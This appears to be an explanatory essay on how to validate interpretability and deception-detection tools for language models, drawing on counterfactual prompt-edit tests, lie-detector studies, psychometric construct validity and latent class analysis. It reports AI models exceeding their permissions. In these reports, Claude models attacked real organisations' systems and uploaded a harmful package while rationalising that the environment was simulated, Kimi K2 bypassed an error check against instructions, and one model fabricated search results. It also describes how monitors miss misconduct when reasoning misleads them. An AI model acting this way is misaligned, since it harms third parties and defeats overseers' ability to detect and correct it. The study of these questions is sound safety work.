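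Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace, and even one unrelated example for every ten made a clear difference. But this may not work reliably. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that a half-and-half mixture lowered activation oracles' success in only two of eight comparisons and raised it in two others.

More realistic training had a larger effect on the oracles' accuracy. They averaged 41.1% across all the directly trained models, 16.3% on models that had picked up a quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% when the quirk was worked into part of a model's original training data instead of being added afterwards.

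Planting can also make a behaviour harder to detect, if it damages the model. *How to train your model organism* reports that 80 of the models Zhong and colleagues had trained to follow yes-or-no rules kept, on average, only 86% of the original model's score for chat quality. After the researchers retrained them with a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is a correlation, and the evidence comes mainly from one tool, but it points the opposite way from the worry about strong traces. A tool's score on planted behaviour could therefore overstate or understate how well it would do on natural behaviour.

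### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

*Would this change your answer?* describes CHIVE, a system that Adam Karvonen and three colleagues built to test tools on natural behaviour. All four had worked on activation oracles and three had worked on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail.

The true cause of a behaviour nobody planted is usually unknown. CHIVE therefore tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. It starts with prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. An AI agent then edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways, and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model counts how many show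 the behaviour.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9, or made a similar mistake, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names "max" and "min" had evidently misled the model.

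The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. The gap makes the labels more reliable, because a rate measured in 30 responses is typically off by about 9 points when the true rate is 50%. But it also removes borderline cases, which tend to be the hardest to predict. The false claims were at least plausible, because the agent had thought each edit worth trying.

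The team removed claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or based on several changes at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. A second model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have been almost the same as running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

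All three kinds of tool had helped investigators in earlier tests on planted behaviour. The table shows each predictor's AUC with and without the tools.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

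None of the tools improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The team tried allowing two or ten consultations instead of five, and reading activations at more or fewer points in the text. With Opus as the predictor, the change in AUC was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each tool without finding an improvement.

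The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, including when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It also held across all 4,433 original claims about Gemma, so the team's choice of which claims to keep does not explain it.

A better tool could improve on these scores, but nobody knows by how much. Some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

### Why the tools did not help

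The predictor did use the tools' output. Depending on the tool and the kind of claim, it reversed its yes-or-no answer in 8% to 16% of cases after consulting a tool, usually to predict that the edit would make no difference. With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, leaving overall accuracy roughly unchanged.

One gain came from a conversation in which Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that the reminder would help.

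In another conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were full of famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for its fame and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer because it noticed that "xqc" appeared only in the default setting.

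The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The NLA descriptions that the predictor read stated the cause outright for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour (0.6%). They hinted at the right connection for 47% of the edits that changed behaviour, but also for 30% of those that didn't. Adding these hints to the predictions made from the conversation raised the AUC by just 0.001, so a careful reader would have learned almost nothing new from them. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models classified the descriptions.

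Planted quirks call for a different kind of search. If a model is hiding the word "tree", an investigator can look for an active concept that nothing in the conversation mentions. This doesn't help in most of CHIVE's cases, because the cause is already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

CHIVE uses natural rather than planted behaviour, and its questions are about why something happened, whereas the questions in the earlier games were mostly about what was hidden. Either difference could explain the failure. Testing CHIVE's kind of question on planted quirks would help to separate their effects.

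The team also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved greatly, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were both trained on the same examples about one of them, the model predicting itself did no better than the other. Neither model seems to have used any special knowledge of its own workings, though they might have with a larger training set.

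### What this means for system cards

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities and safety test results. In its system cards, Anthropic often uses tools like these for questions that researchers cannot settle by editing a prompt. *Would this change your answer?* acknowledges that CHIVE is only a proxy for that work. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations.

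System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". CHIVE does not test such claims directly, but they often imply causal ones. The statement about the bypass is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it considered the bypass illegitimate. A tool can correctly detect that the idea of legitimacy was present without showing whether it affected the decision. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence", and that researchers should ideally confirm them with an intervention.

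Most case studies in system cards do not report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers cannot tell how much the tool added. The study suggests that an easy improvement could be to have a blinded reader write down an explanation before anyone consults the tool.

Some researchers value the tools more for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. The CHIVE team tested this using four published cases in which NLAs had helped explain a model's behaviour, including the planned rhyme in the couplet. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models whose training ended before the NLA work appeared. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tools' suggestions may therefore be less distinctive than they seem, although the test covered only four cases and the people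 who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

In a comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a shorter account of the study, one of the researchers called CHIVE a fair test and the result evidence against the tools. He did not think it tested the strongest case for them, because CHIVE's questions are designed to be answerable by prompt editing. He expects the tools to be most useful where prompt editing is impractical. For instance, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test, and it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which it could do such harm. Or a model might knowingly give an answer whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice.

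These are good reasons to want a tool that works in such cases, but they are not evidence that the present tools do. The obstacles that rule out prompt editing also make the tools' output hard to check.

### Natural falsehoods with known answers

Some developers train their models to avoid or misstate facts about politically sensitive subjects, so researchers can study this kind of dishonesty without planting it and still check the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that often gave false answers on such subjects but occasionally gave correct ones, which suggests that they had the information.

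The team wrote a test of 90 questions and compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of a model without these restrictions. A different model then checked the facts. This reference standard can contain mistakes, but it does not depend on the honesty of the models being tested.

Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were good at detecting the false answers, so at least one method that reads activations worked on behaviour its testers had not planted. But asking the censored model whether its own answer was false worked about as well, and both methods nearly matched the results of asking an uncensored model. The probes' advantage was that they took less compute to run.

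Casademunt and colleagues can check an answer against the facts to see whether it is false, but they have to infer from the model's occasional correct answers that it represented the false ones as false while giving them. They also chose questions that tended to produce a mixture of true and false answers, so the results may not apply to subjects on which a model always refuses or always gives the same false account.

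### Scoring methods by intervention

Benchmarks can also use naturally trained models and score a method by what happens when researchers change the activations it identifies. This doesn't require knowing the network's true mechanism in advance.

To score a proposed circuit, researchers leave its parts alone and replace the activations everywhere else with those from a different prompt. If m measures how strongly the network favours the right answer, then:

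share of behaviour preserved = [m(circuit kept) − m(nothing kept)] ÷ [m(full network) − m(nothing kept)]

Suppose m is 5 for the full network, 1 when researchers replace everything, and 4.4 when they keep only the circuit. The circuit then preserves (4.4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 85%, of the behaviour. A circuit containing the whole network would score 100%, so comparing methods fairly requires circuits of similar size.

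Other methods are meant to find where a network stores a particular quantity. Suppose one identifies certain activations as the place where a model keeps the carried 1 when it adds 27 and 35. To test this, researchers run the same sum but replace those activations with the ones from 21 + 34, which has nothing to carry. If the activations hold only the carry, the answer should change from 62 to 52. An answer of 55 would suggest that they also hold the last digit. The method's score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

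This score depends on whether the model uses the information, whereas a probe's accuracy does not. It can also rank methods fairly if everyone uses the same models, prompts and swaps. Because the models come from ordinary training, a high score cannot be due to traces left by planting a behaviour.

The score does not measure how much of the true mechanism a method has found. Gupta and colleagues could calculate sensitivity and specificity because they knew which parts belonged to their planted circuits, but researchers have no such list for behaviour nobody planted. Two different circuits can each preserve 85% of the behaviour, and a swap may produce the predicted answer by a route the network does not normally use. A method that searches for parts by trying swaps also has an advantage when the score depends on the same kind of swap, even if the test uses new prompts.

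A low score is also ambiguous, because the method may have tested the wrong part of the model, or the model may add numbers without carrying. For addition, researchers can at least work out what the sum should be if the carry changes. To test a claim that a model suspects it is being evaluated, they would first have to decide what the model should do differently without that suspicion, then find a change to the activations that removes only the suspicion.

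## Can what is learned after the fact play the part of autopsy?

An autopsy can show whether a scan taken during the patient's life was right. Researchers might similarly check a reading of a model's activations against evidence that emerges afterwards, such as the model's later behaviour, its training data, or the findings of an investigation after it has done harm. Such evidence matters most for claims about belief and intention, which CHIVE's prompt edits do not test directly.

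### A cause in the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic, to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the reason using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. One user who got a Russian reply had mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne".

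The team then examined five conversations that had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. The model seemed to have fixed on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language.

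Because the signal was so early and persistent, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They guessed that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply mistakenly left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to pick up faint signs of a user's first language and reply in it. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

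This is closer to an autopsy than most evidence about a model's internals. The researchers had a specific hypothesis before they found the examples, and a training file is a different kind of evidence from an activation, so made-up NLA output could not have produced the match.

The match is better evidence of where the behaviour came from than of what the model believed. Training on mismatched pairs could have taught the model to prepare a Russian reply without representing anything about the user, and an NLA might describe that preparation in words similar to those it would use for a belief about the user. Someone who had seen only the English prompts and Russian replies might also have suspected mismatched pairs. All five conversations ended in a switch, so they don't show how often NLA descriptions mention a foreign language when the conversation stays in English. Retraining the model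 without the malformed examples would test the cause more directly.

### Recognition or intention?

In another case from the same audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

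The NLA descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. People, too, can notice that they have misspoken when they didn't intend to misspeak. Evidence of intention would have to come from before the model wrote the answer, and it would be stronger if removing the signal changed what the model did.

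The researchers also used a method that estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. The estimates suggested that the model had computed its answer while processing the question, and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result. This explains where 491 came from, but not why the model did not mention 492.

The lack of an earlier signal does not rule out a plan either, because NLAs can miss things. In some runs of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, yet the NLA descriptions of activations right next to those words contained no mention of suspicion.

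### When is a false statement a lie?

Measuring a deception detector's accuracy requires statements labeled as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They want to detect strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. But a false statement can have several other explanations.

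| Explanation | Example | A test that might distinguish it from a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model gets a recent event wrong because its training ended earlier | Ask again in a setting where it has no reason to lie |
| Reflex | Training has taught the model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice | Change what Alice already knows, and see whether the answers change |
| Role-play | A prompt casts the model as an agent with a security breach to hide from the US President | Tell it to stop role-playing, then ask again |
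| Changed belief | A prompt tells Google's Gemini that it is Qwen, another company's model | Tell it to stop role-playing, and see whether it still makes the claim |

The security breach scenario comes from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had most likely written prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher. If the model took the scene for fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

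With the Qwen prompt, it was very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming it was Qwen, though it readily dropped most MASK roles. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false statement was sincere.

None of the tests in the table is conclusive. A lying model may repeat the lie when questioned, so follow-up questions are least reliable when the suspicion is correct. A model sometimes states an intention to deceive in its written reasoning, which makes the case easy to label. But if researchers use only those cases, they cannot tell whether a detector would work on a model that leaves its intention out of its written reasoning.

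*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) avoids the problem by leaving intention out of the label. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. This label is much easier to apply, but it also counts a model's statements as lies when the model is openly playing a flat-earther.

Even with clear labels, a detector can respond to something other than what it is meant to detect. The team collected 8,916 answers from three models, which replied either as ordinary assistants or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated true answers from false ones well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers, and none of the true ones, followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could score well just by detecting that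 prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

Another test used a request for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes had AUCs below 0.4, so they tended to rate the answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. The team trained a new probe to avoid such confusions, and it did well on every test. There are probably other confusions, though. On a different model, an earlier probe passed all three of the team's tests for known confusions and still had an AUC of only 0.17 when true and false answers both followed the character prompt.

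A model's actions can reveal more than its statements, but a harmful action can also have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* separates misalignment, where a model knows it is going against the user's intent, from a mistake, where it causes harm without realising. It lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained planted defamatory claims about Anthropic. It had apparently mistaken the planted text for an attempt to hijack its instructions, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts. The cases were chosen to make a point, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

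### Investigating an incident

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic said at the time that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought these were part of a simulation.

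In September, Anthropic revised this explanation and reported a fourth incident. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the Python code people install. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic examined the model's activations and behaviour to find out whether it believed this.

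| Evidence about Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| NLA descriptions at actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 (19%) carried a signal that it was real |
| Activations resembling those that come before words like "probably" | 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, 8.2% in a matched control |
| Fresh copies of the model, shown each tool output on its own | Judged 79% of outputs to be from real systems; the original reasoning clearly did so at 1% of actions |
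| Reruns with stronger signs of a real system, just before the model committed to the upload | The share saying the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but harmful actions stayed at about 45% |
| Reruns with an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route |

The first two rows come from the model's internals. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own, but says they weakly suggest the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. In one NLA description, "a real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded, which might mean only that the payment page worked. The 19% figure would be more informative alongside the rate for an environment that really was simulated.

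The NLAs also suggested that the model was making excuses. When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions by saying that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, the NLA descriptions for 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) repeatedly mentioned rationalisation. But the model was arguing that it could continue, so Anthropic accepts that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text.

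Anthropic also compared answers from a second model, an internal research model. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway. It did not appear reliably in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. The signal was therefore not present everywhere, but the answers where the model stopped also contained no argument for continuing, so the benign explanation fits them too.

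The behavioural evidence is stronger. The fresh copies showed that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, and that something about the original context stopped it from doing so. That is good evidence of biased reasoning, but not that the model secretly knew the truth. The last row of the table even counts against secret knowledge, because adding a line about being on the real internet should have made little difference if the model had known this all along. It may have had doubts and discounted them. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading.

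Behaviour gave a clearer answer for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed it had permission. In reruns, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate. A banner saying access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The attack therefore seems to have depended on whether the model thought it was authorised, and Anthropic could establish this without reading any activations.

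Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but found no single one, unlike in the language-switching case. Milder biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in respecting limits reasoned with less bias, averaging 2.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.1 for the released model. This suggests a remedy but does not show what Mythos 5 believed during the incident.

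Anthropic was investigating its own models, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an evaluator that published a proposal for such investigations in July. METR's access includes access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information.

### Checking only what a monitor flags

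An investigation can begin only after someone notices an incident. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the three affected organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them.

Anthropic found the first three incidents through an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic found only because it was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found all four known incidents and no others as severe. But Claude reviewed only flagged transcripts, so it could not have found any incidents the scan missed.

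This is a form of verification bias, which arises when the chance of checking a case depends on its test result. Suppose 20 of a developer's 1,000 transcripts contain bad behaviour. A monitor flags 30 transcripts, 15 of which are bad.

| | Bad | Not bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and checked | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged, never checked | 5 | 965 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The developer checks only the 30 flagged transcripts and finds 15 bad ones. The developer can correctly calculate that half of the flags were right, but has no information about the unflagged transcripts, which include 5 more bad ones. The monitor caught 15 of the 20 bad transcripts, so its sensitivity is 75%, but it appears to be 100% because the developer knows only about the bad transcripts that were flagged.

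The missed cases may also be the most worrying. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A human reviewer who relied on the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

Routinely checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would reveal missed cases, but when these are rare, the developer must check many transcripts to find any. If the developer checks 100 of the 970, there is a 58% chance of finding none of the five missed cases. Finding none would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 27 missed cases, which would mean a sensitivity of only 36%. Checking half of the unflagged transcripts would reduce the chance of finding none to 3%. If that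 check found two, the developer could double the number to estimate four missed cases and a sensitivity of 15 out of 19, or 79%.

Random checks work only if the reviewer can recognise a bad transcript. This is feasible when the transcript shows an attack on a real company, but much harder when it contains a lie. For claims about motives, researchers can instead work out what each explanation predicts and test those predictions.

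*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of this kind. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot, had to add an automatic error check to some code and then save its work. Existing errors in the code blocked the save, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing them. The investigators suspected that it was avoiding work. As that explanation predicts, it bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix. If it had sincerely thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

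To test whether the model was hiding what it had done, the investigators also let it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work. It did not choose a narrower review after getting around the check. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they noted that the model might have suspected a test.

Writing such predictions down in advance would stop researchers from adjusting an explanation to fit what they later find. It would also record the predictions that failed. The language-switching case is known because the hypothesis led to matching data, but a reader cannot tell how many other NLA readings led to none.

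Suppose a team records 40 hypotheses based on NLA readings before it searches the training data. It later confirms 12, refutes 8 and cannot settle the other 20. The hypotheses were right in 60% of the settled cases, but the true figure for all 40 could be from 30% to 80%, depending on how many of the unsettled ones are right.

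## Can agreement among imperfect methods replace a reference standard?

Later evidence may never settle what a model believed, but researchers can still check whether several imperfect methods agree and whether their results change in the way a theory of belief would predict. Psychologists have long used this approach to validate tests of traits such as anxiety and intelligence, which they cannot observe directly. Agreement is informative only if the methods don't tend to make the same mistakes, which is hard to establish.

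### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that people are assumed to have and that a test is assumed to reflect. *Construct validity* is the argument that the test does measure that attribute. A psychologist has to make this argument whenever no available criterion is good enough to serve as the standard.

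Suppose students who score higher on a test also have sweatier palms when they hear they have failed an exam, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). That correlation is enough to use the test to predict sweaty palms. But if a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also hate to fail.

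Other results can help decide between the two explanations. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the scores also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends (0.45), how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking (0.55), and an existing anxiety questionnaire (0.68). They hardly correlate with social class or career goals, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these measures is a reference standard for anxiety, but only the anxiety theory predicts the whole pattern.

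Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of predicted relationships a "nomological network", or network of laws. People who use a test need to accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist counts only physical attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggression and the second that it does. Researchers who disagree about what counts as a belief in a language model have the same problem.

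Some predictions are about how groups differ. A questionnaire on attitudes to the church should give different results for churchgoers and other people, but it should not separate them perfectly, because that would suggest it measured attendance instead of attitude. Other predictions are about change. To test these, a researcher can try to induce the state the test is meant to measure and see whether the score changes. Success on many different kinds of prediction is stronger evidence than success on many similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all.

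A failed prediction may mean the test is bad, the theory is wrong or the experiment was flawed. A researcher who changes the theory in response has to test the new version on new data.

This process rarely produces a single figure like sensitivity, but it can set limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is irrelevant to creativity, at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, perhaps at least 36% reflects creativity. The true share would then be between 36% and 84%.

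Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the network account with a stricter one by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which requires that the attribute exist and cause the test result. Freiesleben prefers the network account for abilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. The stricter account is harder to reject for a claim that a model secretly suspects it is being tested, because the claim is that something inside the model exists and affects both its behaviour and the tool's output.

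### Agreement caused by the method

Two measures can also agree because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validation), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validation).

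One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The second figure is low partly because the word test was unreliable. Even so, the ratings seem to have depended more on the method than on the trait, perhaps because children gave the classmates they liked high ratings on everything.

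Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Giving someone the same test twice shows whether the test is reliable. Agreement between two very different methods is better evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, summarises his history of it. A thermometer shows how much a fluid has expanded. To convert that into a temperature, we need to know how the fluid's volume depends on temperature, and finding that out seems to require a thermometer already known to be correct.

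The choice of fluid made a large difference to the temperature reading. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water agreed at 0°C and 100°C because their makers calibrated them at those points. But when the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one 26°C.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best thermometer fluid by mixing hot and cold water and comparing thermometer readings with the mixture's calculated temperature. For a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, on a scale where water boiled at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Mercury came closest, but the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and testing it would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

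In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that needed fewer assumptions. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type should at least agree with each other, a property he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another read 354°C. Regnault chose air thermometers because two of them, containing air at different densities, stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C.

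Comparability can rule out a bad instrument but can't show that a good one is correct, because every air thermometer could be wrong in the same way. A thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes comparability as a minimal condition for measurement and says that Regnault had no final proof. Even his air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, which he used for a small correction. Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and may then use the better one to correct the first.

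Agreement among imperfect methods was sometimes the best evidence available. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, including timing how long a hot object took to cool and measuring how much air expanded. According to NYU's notes, Chang considers each of these methods as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and says their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement was still useful evidence, because errors in timing the cooling were unlikely to match errors in measuring the air.

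The interpretability equivalent of Regnault's test is to build the same kind of tool more than once and compare the results. Sparse autoencoders partly failed such a test when about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

### Calculating accuracy from agreement

*Latent class analysis* is a way to estimate how accurate several tests are without knowing the truth about any case. The latent, or hidden, class is whether each person really has the disease. Hui and Walter set out a well-known version of the method in 1980.

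Two tests on one group of people can produce four patterns: both positive, both negative, or one of each in either order. The proportions must add up to 1, so once three are known, the fourth is too. But there are five unknowns: how common the disease is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Many combinations of these would produce the same results. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests give enough proportions to estimate every unknown, provided that the tests' errors are independent.

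| Design | Free proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

Hui and Walter's original design used two tests in two populations. The disease must be more common in one population than the other, and each test's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both. Spectrum bias makes the second condition doubtful if one population has mostly advanced disease.

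A simplified case shows how the calculation works. Suppose each of three methods is equally accurate on true cases and non-cases. Let p₁ be the share of cases that method 1 gets right, and a₁₂ the share on which methods 1 and 2 agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent:

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This can be rearranged as 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Combining the equations for all three pairs gives:

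(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose methods 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24, or 0.64, so method 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for method 2 and 70% for method 3, even though nobody has checked any of the cases. The agreement rates would be the same if the methods were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the analyst also has to assume that they do better than guessing.

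Now suppose methods 1 and 2 are both wrong on the same 20% of cases. They always agree, and each is right 80% of the time. Method 3 is right 70% of the time and makes its errors independently, so it agrees with each of the others on 62% of cases. The formula then overestimates the accuracy of methods 1 and 2 at 100% and underestimates that of method 3 at 62%.

*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the estimates from three tests "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent. Shared errors are common, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. With four or more tests, an analyst can allow for some shared errors, but has to decide which tests might share them, ideally from knowledge of how the tests work.

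Researchers use latent class models even when a post-mortem examination is possible. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, a study of tests for a tapeworm, treated the post-mortem examination as one of four fallible tests. Two of the others were similar antibody-based laboratory tests, which is a reason to suspect that they shared errors.

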